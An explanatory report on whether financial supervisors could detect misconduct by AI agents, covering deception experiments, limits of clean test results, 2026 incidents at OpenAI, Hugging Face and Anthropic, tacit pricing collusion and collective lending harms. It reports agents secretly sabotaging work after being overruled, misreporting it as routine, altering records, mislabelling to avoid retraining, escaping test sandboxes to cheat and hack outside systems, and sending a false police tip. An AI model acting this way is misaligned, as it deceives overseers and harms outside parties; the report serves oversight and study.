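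### Experiments with deceptive agents

In the best-known early experiment, in 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, made GPT-4 the trading agent of an invented investment firm. The agent's manager wrote that the firm was in trouble and needed better results, the agent failed to find good trades, and a colleague forecast a downturn. The agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it bought the shares anyway, and it nearly always gave the manager a reason other than the tip.

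The result attracted attention because nobody had told GPT-4 to lie. But the researchers had written the pressure, the tip and the opportunity into a single scenario, which they ran in a simulated market. The experiment could show that such deception was possible, but not how often a trading agent at a real firm would do the same. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models in longer simulations, with 20 runs per model. In one simulation, the agent worked on a fictional research project at an AI company. In the backstory, its managers had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the project in 11 of its 20 runs. In one of these, it disabled the step it had objected to and reported the job as a routine success, and all the usual signs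 of a completed job were present. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked whether the job had used the approved settings and whether the summary left anything out.

In another simulation, a founder who is closing down his start-up has paid himself $35,000 and later asks the agent to tidy the files so that the payment no longer appears. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent altered a lasting company record in a way that could hide evidence against him. The table shows this count out of 20 runs for eight of the models.

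| Model | Interfered with the project secretly | Interfered without permission but said so | Altered the founder's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |

A model that did well in one simulation could do badly in the other. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the research project but altered the founder's records in almost every run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never altered the records but overrode its managers in more than half its runs. A bank that picks an agent for its obedience may therefore get one that also obeys a dishonest manager. Such an agent helps its user mislead others, including the supervisor, but does not mislead the user. A few runs went wrong because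 the agent defied the user instead. In one, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

These rates don't predict how often agents at banks would deceive anyone. The researchers searched for situations that produced failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing some of the models, so a low score may only mean that they never found the version that would have made that model fail. An AI model also scored the transcripts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised similar doubts about a related simulation from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and about AI companies' incentives in publishing such work. Two of the summer study's five authors work for Anthropic.

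Claude did worst, though, in the study's experiment on AI models that check other models' work. Firms with thousands of agents may need such checkers because no team of people could read all the logs. The checker read a transcript in which an AI had refused an instruction, and had to label it as compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use that label to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 per cent of 90 attempts. When told that the "compliant" label would have this consequence, it was wrong in 3 per cent.

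Models from four other companies were wrong in 1 to 14 per cent of attempts under the first prompt. But the researchers had chosen transcripts on subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance, and a model checking mortgage advice would probably have less reason to distort its answers. A stricter definition of compliance also raised Opus 4.8's accuracy substantially, to 92 per cent of attempts.

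### What clean tests can prove

A bank might tell its supervisor that it has tested its own agent 1,000 times and seen no deception. Suppose that the agent misleads people in a share p of its tasks, that the tests are independent of one another, and that they resemble real work. The chance of n clean tests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

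(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p. If the true rate were any higher than 3/n, a clean set of tests would have been a fluke with odds of less than one in twenty.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible in a million daily actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
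| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. Still, it shows how little a respectable-sounding test may rule out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 altered no records in 20 runs of the founder simulation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. (For so few tests the shortcut 3/n is slightly too high.)

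Monitoring an agent at work can cover many more cases than testing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour at a rate below 0.0002 per cent, or two in a million. A tester would need about 1.5 million runs without any dishonesty to show that the rate was that low. But monitoring can count only the dishonesty it detects, so the figure would omit an agent's most successful deceptions.

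### When an agent can tell that it is being tested

The calculation also fails if the agent behaves differently in tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. More runs of the same test would not have revealed this, but researchers exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road.

Suppose that an agent recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other tests provide any information, so the bound rises from 3/n to

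3 / ((1 − r) × n).

If the agent recognises nine in ten tests as tests, 1,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 100 from tests it does not recognise, and the possible failures in a million daily actions rise from 3,000 to 30,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results can put a limit on its failures. The tester rarely knows what share of tests the agent recognises.

Some current models recognise tests. In the research simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It behaved no better in those runs, interfering secretly in seven of them and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues note that the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, and a model may also recognise a test without writing that it has.

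Other evidence shows more directly that models can behave differently under different conditions. Schoen and colleagues (2025), cited in the summer study, found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. The AI checkers gave different answers after a change to one sentence about how those answers would be used. And OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding computer systems during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses.

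The OpenAI result shows that a test can also make an agent look worse than it would be at work. A supervisor who receives a bank's test results can't simply add a safety margin, because the supervisor doesn't know whether the results are too good or too bad. It would help to know how closely the test set-up matched the real one, and whether anyone had compared the agent's behaviour in the two.

### Incidents on real systems

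The most revealing incidents of 2026 happened during AI companies' testing and internal work, but the agents involved acted on other organisations' real computers.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. Several agents looked for the answers instead of solving the problems. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with monitoring that uses a language model to pick out real threats. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system, but Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agents they were.

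OpenAI had earlier clues. On 27 June a security tool picked up unusual activity by agents in the test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led OpenAI to an internal server that agents had taken over. It shut the server down, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had been leaving one another messages on internal systems since May, but the people in charge of incidents did not yet understand what this meant.

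A further alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those login details after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Neither company could have explained the incident alone, because each held only part of the evidence.

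Deception played only a limited part in the breach of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Had the cheating gone unnoticed, the test scores would have misled OpenAI about its models' abilities, even if no agent had made a false statement. Hugging Face also mentions decoy activity that its investigators had to separate from the real damage. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said Hugging Face believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

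The breach prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, Fortune (2026) reported. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems, the earliest in April. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

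The January case took about seven months to find, although Anthropic says that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in any of the four cases. The evidence was in the company's own files throughout. This may worry a supervisor more than an agent that hides its actions, because a bank that has only just deployed agents is unlikely to search its logs more thoroughly than an AI company.

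In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents, some on US government websites. The company judged their real-world impact minimal. In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip about "someone matching the description", though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited purchases and new accounts but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

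Anthropic took about two months to detect a false tip that Claude had submitted to the police, and told them on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip was plainly false and could have misled a detective. But Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, rather than to any plan to deceive.

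The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the police's main chance of noticing the tip themselves. A bank's controls could have the same effect. If they quietly reject an agent's odd payments, no customer loses money or complains, and perhaps nobody asks why the agent attempted them.

### Is a dishonest employee any different?

Banks have always had some employees who lie, and supervisors have coped without knowing what those employees were thinking. The standard defence is reconciliation, which means comparing a firm's records with records that somebody else keeps, such as a bank statement. Nick Leeson, whose hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, ran both its trading in Singapore and the office that recorded the trades. An AI agent that writes the only log of its own actions is in much the same position, so somebody else should keep a second record.

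Reconciliation would have worked in several of the cases above. The founder's lawyer planned to recalculate the investors' money from the bank statements, which the agent could not edit, so the $35,000 would probably have been discovered however well the agent had tidied the files. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by comparing their findings. Even in the research simulation, where the completion report looked normal, measurements of the trained model were consistent with the disabled step having had no effect. This is an advantage of outcome-focused supervision if someone other than the agent measures the outcome.

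False reasons are much harder to catch. In the trading experiment, the shares, price and date would all have matched the broker's records, because the purchase happened and only the explanation was false. The FCA could use its daily trade reports to spot a purchase made just before a merger announcement. But it would then have to show that the agent had used the tip, and the firm's file would contain an innocent explanation. Reconciliation is just as weak when an agent leaves out a warning or recommends a poor product, since there may be no second record of what the customer should have heard.

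Agents also differ from employees in ways that affect detection. If one of a bank's hundred clerks is dishonest, any of the other 99 might notice and report it. A hundred copies of the same agent are likely to misreport in the same situation, and possibly none would report the others. If the bank uses another copy as the checker, the second record is hardly independent. Investigators of human fraud can often follow the money to whoever gained, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were after a test score, which leaves no money to trace.

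An AI agent is in some ways easier to investigate than a human employee. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts once it knew what to look for, while no employer has a written record of nearly everything its staff considered and did. A firm can also put the same agent back in the same situation many times and vary one detail, as the experimenters did with the AI checkers. The agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually reached a decision, as Lynch and colleagues warn, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start.

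The comparison with employees holds for money and events that an outsider also records, and a supervisor would have a fair chance of noticing if an agent lied about those. It does not hold for the agent's reasons or omissions, or for any record that the agent or its copies can change.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that three leading US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank could sincerely answer yes and be wrong, as OpenAI might have been in June. It would be less likely to be wrong about which records its agents can write or alter, and who compares those records with other sources. A supervisor who can't code can ask about this and then check a few transactions.

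## Would a supervisor notice AI agents that keep prices high without an agreement?

A supervisor could confirm that a bank's records are accurate and still miss that its customers are paying too much. Suppose two banks each let an AI agent set the interest rates on their personal loans. Each agent finds that whenever it cuts its rate, the other soon follows, so it stops cutting. Neither agent has lied, disobeyed anyone or contacted the other, and the banks' logs would match outside records. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

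### Why courts look for an agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them £2 a unit. Both price in whole pounds, and each week 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At £8, each shop sells 50 and makes £300. A shop that cuts its price to £7 wins all 100 customers and makes £500 that week. But the other shop may retaliate, and if both charge £4 from the second week, each makes £100 a week. The shop that cut its price first is then ahead after one week, level after two, and behind after three, with £700 instead of the £900 it would have made at £8. Two patient shopkeepers who understand this can go on charging £8 without ever discussing it.

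The sellers would have broken the law by agreeing on £8 over the phone, but they probably haven't if they reached that price by looking in each other's windows. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that American courts now generally require an express agreement, and that in 1993 the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". One reason is that tacit collusion is hard to prove, since judges can't read sellers' minds and honest competitors with similar costs often charge similar prices. Another is that nobody has found a workable remedy. In a 1988 case the judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices. EU and UK law also covers looser forms of coordination, but matching prices alone are not enough there either.

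The gap mattered less when people set all the prices. Tacit collusion is hard for people because it takes patience and somebody usually undercuts the others. Those who want a dependable cartel therefore have to talk, which produces emails, phone records and sometimes a confession. The ban on price-fixing is technology-neutral, since it covers a deal made over lunch or through software. But courts expect the kind of evidence that people leave when they collude, and an algorithm that learns not to undercut may leave none.

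### Programs that learned to stop undercutting

Much of the current debate goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program was designed to maximise its own profit by choosing among 15 prices, given what both programs had charged in the previous round. It estimated how profitable each price was, usually chose the best, and occasionally tried another at random.

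In most versions, profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, although nobody had programmed them to retaliate. Over the next few rounds, both prices climbed back up. Adding competitors weakened the effect. In the main version, profits fell from 85 per cent of the way to the monopoly level with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

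Other researchers dispute what the programs had learned. Hartline and colleagues cite den Boer and colleagues (2022), who examined the same kind of program and found too little evidence that it systematically learns to collude, and Abada and Lambin (2023), who showed that seemingly collusive prices can result from too little experimenting. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes an even simpler route to high prices, which Hansen and colleagues found in 2021. Two identical programs that use no randomness will always try a new price at the same moment. In the example of the two shops, both would go down to £7 and make £250 each instead of £300. Each program would learn that cutting the price reduces its earnings, and would never learn that cutting it alone brings in £500.

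Customers pay the same high price in all these cases. But an investigator who searches a program for a plan to punish rivals will not find one if the program has merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

Calvano's programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down, which would take centuries at one price change a day. So the best evidence from outside the laboratory is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020). Stations there must report every price change to the competition authority, mainly so that apps can show drivers where fuel is cheapest. Pricing software became widely available around 2017. Stations did not disclose whether they had bought it, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors.

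In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose by 28 per cent when both appeared to adopt the software, but did not change when only one did. The increase started about a year after the second station switched, which is roughly what one would expect if the programs had to learn. The study can't prove this, because it inferred which stations used the software and could not examine the programs. It is still an encouraging example for a supervisor, because academics found the pattern within about three years using prices that an authority already collected, without a whistleblower or a confession.

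### Language models and trading programs

Unlike Calvano's programs, language models don't need centuries of practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they can also work in many different markets from instructions in ordinary language, which makes them more plausible as real pricing agents.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested this in 2024 with agents based on GPT-4, in a market much like Calvano's. The agents saw past prices and profits, wrote notes for their own later use, and set prices for 300 rounds. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, but prices settled above the competitive level. Prices also varied with small changes in the instructions, and agents told not to "undermine profitability" charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more. A firm could write either instruction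 without intending to keep prices high, and a supervisor who read it would have little reason to object.

GPT-4 is an old model, but similar behaviour has appeared since. *Institutional AI* (2026) replicates an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a market between them, each specialising in different products, without communicating directly. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, reported on an Anthropic experiment with several agents that ended in price cooperation and sabotage. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and concluded that monitoring what an agent writes about its own reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard against collusion by itself.

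The main challenge to this research is that its markets are artificial. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms have different models, private instructions and unequal information. Collusion may well be harder to sustain among such varied agents. If so, the risk would be greatest where competitors rent the same model from one supplier and give it much the same instructions, which is not unusual in finance.

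Traders in financial markets can also collude for profit by holding back. Dou, Goldstein and Ji ran the Wharton simulation in which trading programs learned to manipulate prices without communicating. Several programs received the same private information about what an asset was worth. They learned to trade on it cautiously, which kept the price wrong for longer and earned each of them more than competing hard would have. If they had competed hard, they would have traded heavily until the price reflected the information and no profit was left.

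The programs reached this result in two ways. When prices contained little random noise, a program could tell from the price that a rival had traded too heavily, and punished it by trading heavily as well. When there was a lot of noise, the programs overreacted to unlucky losses and gave up on aggressive trading, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". The surveillance that exchanges developed after the Sarao case would not help with either, because every order is genuine and an investigator would have to notice trades that the programs did not make.

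### The regret test

Hartline and colleagues propose testing for collusion by measuring a seller's regret, which is the extra profit it could have earned by systematically changing its prices, given what its rivals charged. The test does not depend on messages, intentions or source code. A competing seller will already be charging about the best price it can, so its regret should be close to zero. A colluding seller keeps passing up profitable price cuts, so its regret should be higher.

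In the two-shop example, each shop makes £300 a week at £8 and could make £500 by charging £7, so its regret is £200. The table shows how regret shrinks as the common price falls.

| Price at both shops | Weekly profit of each shop | Profit from the best price cut | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £300 | £500 (at £7) | £200 |
| £6 | £200 | £300 (at £5) | £100 |
| £5 | £150 | £200 (at £4) | £50 |
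| £4 | £100 | £100 (at £3) | £0 |

The calculation leaves out retaliation by design. It estimates what the shop would have earned at £7 with its rival still at £8. Staying at £8 is sensible because the shop fears a price war, so a shop that colludes for that reason will show a large regret week after week.

For a seller with unit cost c that charges price pₜ in round t, the full definition is

regret = the largest value, over all rules σ, of the average over all rounds of
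(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ).

Here xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold at price p in that round, given its rivals' prices. The rule σ can replace any of the seller's prices with another. For example, it might change every £8 price to £7 and leave the other prices unchanged.

Hartline and colleagues show that a colluding seller could pass a test that only compared her profit with what she would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Put into pounds, their example has two sellers who keep their price at £66. One of them can recognise customers who would never pay that much, and charges them £30. No single price would have earned her more, because she would have lost either the poorer customers or the high profit on the others. But she could have made more by charging £60 instead of £66 each time, so she would fail the full test.

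For each round, the regulator needs the price the seller charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its algorithm might have chosen each price. The seller has to try every price occasionally at random, because nobody knows what a shop would have sold at £7 if it never charged £7. The test uses the probabilities to give rare prices more weight. If a shop charges £7 in one week out of 100 and sells 100 units that week, the test counts 10,000 sales for that week and none for the other 99, which averages out at the correct figure of 100 a week. The regulator also needs a range in which the seller's cost must lie, but not the exact cost or the rivals' data.

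The regulator then adds a margin for error to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the regulator's target regret, so a seller with too little data fails.

The test can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices, each charged at least 1 per cent of the time, and the error margin is a tenth of the highest price. Under the paper's formula, guaranteeing 95 per cent confidence then requires about 1.7 billion rounds. That guarantee has to hold even in the most difficult markets, and a test might need far less data in practice. But a method that could work for a huge online retailer, which makes millions of pricing decisions a day, is of little use for a petrol station.

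### False alarms and missed collusion

Some competitive sellers would fail the test. A shop might refuse to try certain prices because it prefers £2.99 to £3.00 or knows that its customers would be furious. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) deals with this by assuming the worst about any price the seller has not tried, and passing the seller if its regret is low even then. A seller may also be bad at pricing. A shopkeeper who has charged £8 for years without thinking about it has the same £200 of regret as a colluding one. The 2024 paper accepts that such sellers will fail, on the grounds that good pricing algorithms are available and a regulator can reasonably expect firms to use them. That is a big step beyond current law, which does not require firms to be competent at pricing.

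Other sellers would pass when they should fail, because the test assumes whichever plausible cost is most favourable to the seller. Suppose the shops' product costs £2 but could plausibly cost £6. At a cost of £6, each shop would make £100 by charging £8 and the same by cutting its price to £7, so the test would find no regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations with learning programs that had settled on high prices. The programs failed the test when the regulator knew the cost fairly precisely, but passed when the permitted range extended far above the true cost. The regulator therefore has to investigate what the product costs to supply, which is ordinary and rather slow work.

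Banning algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices might not prevent high prices. Many economists regard such threats as essential to collusion, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can arise without them. In their model, the first seller uses a "no-regret" learning algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have, or more. The second seller then picks its prices at random, using fixed probabilities, and never reacts to the first seller, so it cannot make threats. If those probabilities earn the second seller a reasonable profit, both sellers do well and have little reason to change strategy. Numerical tests suggest that prices can reach at least 74 per cent of the monopoly level.

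In this model, the first seller would pass the regret test honestly, but the second would fail because it could earn more by responding to the first. So the test can still detect the problem, but only if the regulator applies it to every seller in the market.

### RealPage

The leading real case of pricing software and collusion concerns American rents. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software from RealPage, a Texas company, recommended daily rents to landlords using private data on what nearby competitors were charging. Landlords could reject the recommendations, but former RealPage employees said landlords accepted as many as 90 per cent of them. In one Seattle neighbourhood, ten firms managed 70 per cent of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's software in at least some of their buildings.

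RealPage had hidden very little of this. Its website told landlords that they could outperform the market by 3 to 7 per cent, and an executive said at a conference in 2021 that he thought the software was driving rent increases. The Department of Justice, which enforces US competition law, had examined RealPage closely in 2017, when the company bought its main competitor, and had allowed the purchase. Tenants had less information. One in Boston could not understand why her rent was going up at the start of the pandemic, when people were leaving the city, and she had no way of knowing that her landlord used the software.

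Renters began suing within months of the article. The Department of Justice sued in August 2024, 22 months after the article, and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. A trade group says the software reached "critical mass" in about 2016, so about six years passed before the article and about eight before the government's lawsuit.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges two agreements between RealPage and its customers, one to share confidential data and the other to use software that both sides knew would align rents. The software had "guardrails" that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up, and RealPage held meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing.

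RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages (Rico, 2025). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a judge approved the deal in May 2026. The software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend a rent, but RealPage may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a current lease. Any cap on price changes must restrict increases and decreases equally. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

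In October 2026 another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). WSOC-TV reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case continued after the federal deal. It is still unclear how much the software raised rents, because many of the cities where landlords used it were also short of housing.

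In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential prices and tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either. This is a good example of technology-neutral reasoning, and it fits RealPage well because the company was a go-between with contracts, shared data and meetings, so the government could point to agreements.

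Pricing agents that learn independently can keep prices high without an intermediary to coordinate them. The RealPage settlement lets the company base its recommendations on a landlord's own data and on public information. A hundred landlords could each buy a separate agent that reads the public listings, learns that competitors match every discount, and stops offering discounts. The landlords would comply with every term of the settlement, and a prosecutor would have no contract or meeting to show a court as evidence of an agreement.

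### What a financial supervisor could check

Complaints would help little with loans priced this way, because a customer who pays 9 per cent and sees other lenders charging 9 per cent has no obvious reason to complain. Firms' own reviews may not help much either. The Consumer Duty requires firms to assess whether a product offers fair value. They may compare its price with those of similar products, but the comparison will look fine if all the prices have risen together.

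The Duty has one advantage over the ban on price-fixing, in that it requires a reasonable relationship between what customers pay and what they get, whether or not firms have agreed on anything. The FCA, which can also enforce competition law in financial services, could therefore question a lender about its margins without first proving collusion.

To decide whom to question, the FCA could copy the German petrol study and check whether margins widen after competing firms hand their pricing to agents. For mortgages, it already receives data on individual loans and can estimate what lenders pay for their funds. It would also need to know when each lender switched, which it won't learn from an occasional voluntary survey. Even then, margins can widen for innocent reasons, for example because lenders expect more borrowers to default.

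The regret test suits lending less well. It assumes that every unit costs the seller the same, whereas the cost of a loan depends on how likely the borrower is to repay. The regulator would have to allow a wide range of costs, which would let colluders pass. The test also needs random prices, and a bank would struggle to explain to customers that it charged similar borrowers different prices to collect data for an audit. Foreign currency would be a better place to start, since the wholesale price is public and much the same for every customer.

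Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose in *The Agentic Regulator* that regulators run their own agents to search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion. That would suit this problem better than inspecting one firm at a time, because a single lender charging 9 per cent looks normal. But someone would still have to decide how wide a margin is suspicious and find out what the loans cost to provide.

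## Can a supervisor see harm that no single firm's records show?

When lenders' agents keep interest rates high, the lenders gain, so an investigator can look for the profit. But some harms that build up across many decisions benefit nobody. For example, if several banks rent the same model and it misreads a document, their agents may all sell the same bond on the same morning. Or a bank's lending programs may each treat applicants consistently but together turn away one kind of customer. Every firm can pass its own checks in these cases, because each check covers only some of the decisions that together cause the harm.

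### Two hundred programs that all pass the check

Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander built a worked example of the lending problem. In it, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compare two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has "thin files", meaning little credit history, as young people and recent immigrants often do. A lender's estimates for this group are less certain, and a cautious lender marks uncertain estimates down:

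score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty.

In the simulation, average creditworthiness is 0.5 in both groups, but uncertainty is 0.30 for thick files and 0.65 for thin ones. If caution is 0.3, roughly where the simulation starts, the formula gives average scores of 0.41 for thick files and 0.305 for thin ones. If caution rises to 1, the averages fall to 0.20 and −0.15. The gap between the groups more than triples, although the applicants are the same.

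The bank checks each program by testing whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision. Every program always passes because the score already includes the markdown.

The researchers ran 200 such programs for 400 steps. The programs shared a signal about loan losses and grew more cautious as they responded to it. The gap between the two groups' approval rates rose from 5 percentage points to 41, but the check found no violations. In a second version, a monitor watched the gap across all 200 programs. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the programs and corrected the rest of the drift. That held the gap at 5.2 points.

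The 41 points alone are not a reason for alarm. The researchers set the rate at which caution grew, and the programs were simple formulas, not language models. The monitor could also see the true gap immediately, and the simulation did not count the cost of lost business. The paper accepts that its figures won't carry over to real lending, but it is still true there, as a matter of logic, that a check that takes the score as given cannot detect a problem with the score.

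A bank could find this problem in its own records by comparing approval rates for applicants with thin and thick credit files. So the FCA would do better to ask for those rates than to inspect the check. Approval rates are harder to compare across groups that lenders don't record, such as ethnic groups.

The paper also tests an alarm for problems that nobody has named in advance. It compares the mix of decisions a bank expected with the mix it observes:

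M₂ = 1 − D / log 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. M₂ is 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For example, if a bank expects a program to approve 90 per cent of applicants and it approves 70 per cent, M₂ falls only to about 0.95, so the alarm has to be sensitive.

In a simulation, this alarm typically went off 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for an alarm that counted prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the drift so that permitted decisions shifted first, which favored this alarm. It can also miss harm that doesn't change the totals. If a bank refused more applicants with little credit history and approved equally many more with long credit histories, its overall approval rate would stay the same.

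### When no agent checks the whole job

Inside a firm, someone has to combine what the separate records show. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders who each had a separate part of the job.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both with these patients, so the finished program showed which goal the agents had given up.

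Teams generally sacrificed more patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was about 1 point lower. On another task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a firm can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

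The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Coders in a team were less likely to run the whole program on real patient data. When they found that it missed patients, they more often ignored the problem, excused it or passed it on. On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 points more cases than a team. The difference was 4 points after allowing for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

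Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document at the start and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work. The study covered only Claude models, and an AI model judged the transcripts. Anthropic supported the work and employs two of its authors.

A supervisor who read the eight coders' logs might find eight completed tasks and no problem with any of them. Before 2007, the Bank of England and the FSA left a similar gap in supervision between them.

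The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes a related danger in a proposed system of fifty investment agents. One agent might misread a policy statement, and every later agent would treat the mistake as fact. Reviewing agents may miss the mistake, since some studies find that they tend to approve what they are given. Nobody has measured how often this happens at real investment firms.

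A bank can put one agent, or preferably one person, in charge of the whole job, but this is not possible when the agents belong to competing banks.

### AI agents that ignored the crowd

Herding is when many market participants take the same action at once because they copy one another or reason alike. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond to similar prompts in the same way (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined the same possibility (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

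An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists at first seems to contradict this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study with four language models in place of the original 32 traders, who were finance professionals in London. The professionals had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right 70 per cent of the time and could see all the earlier trades.

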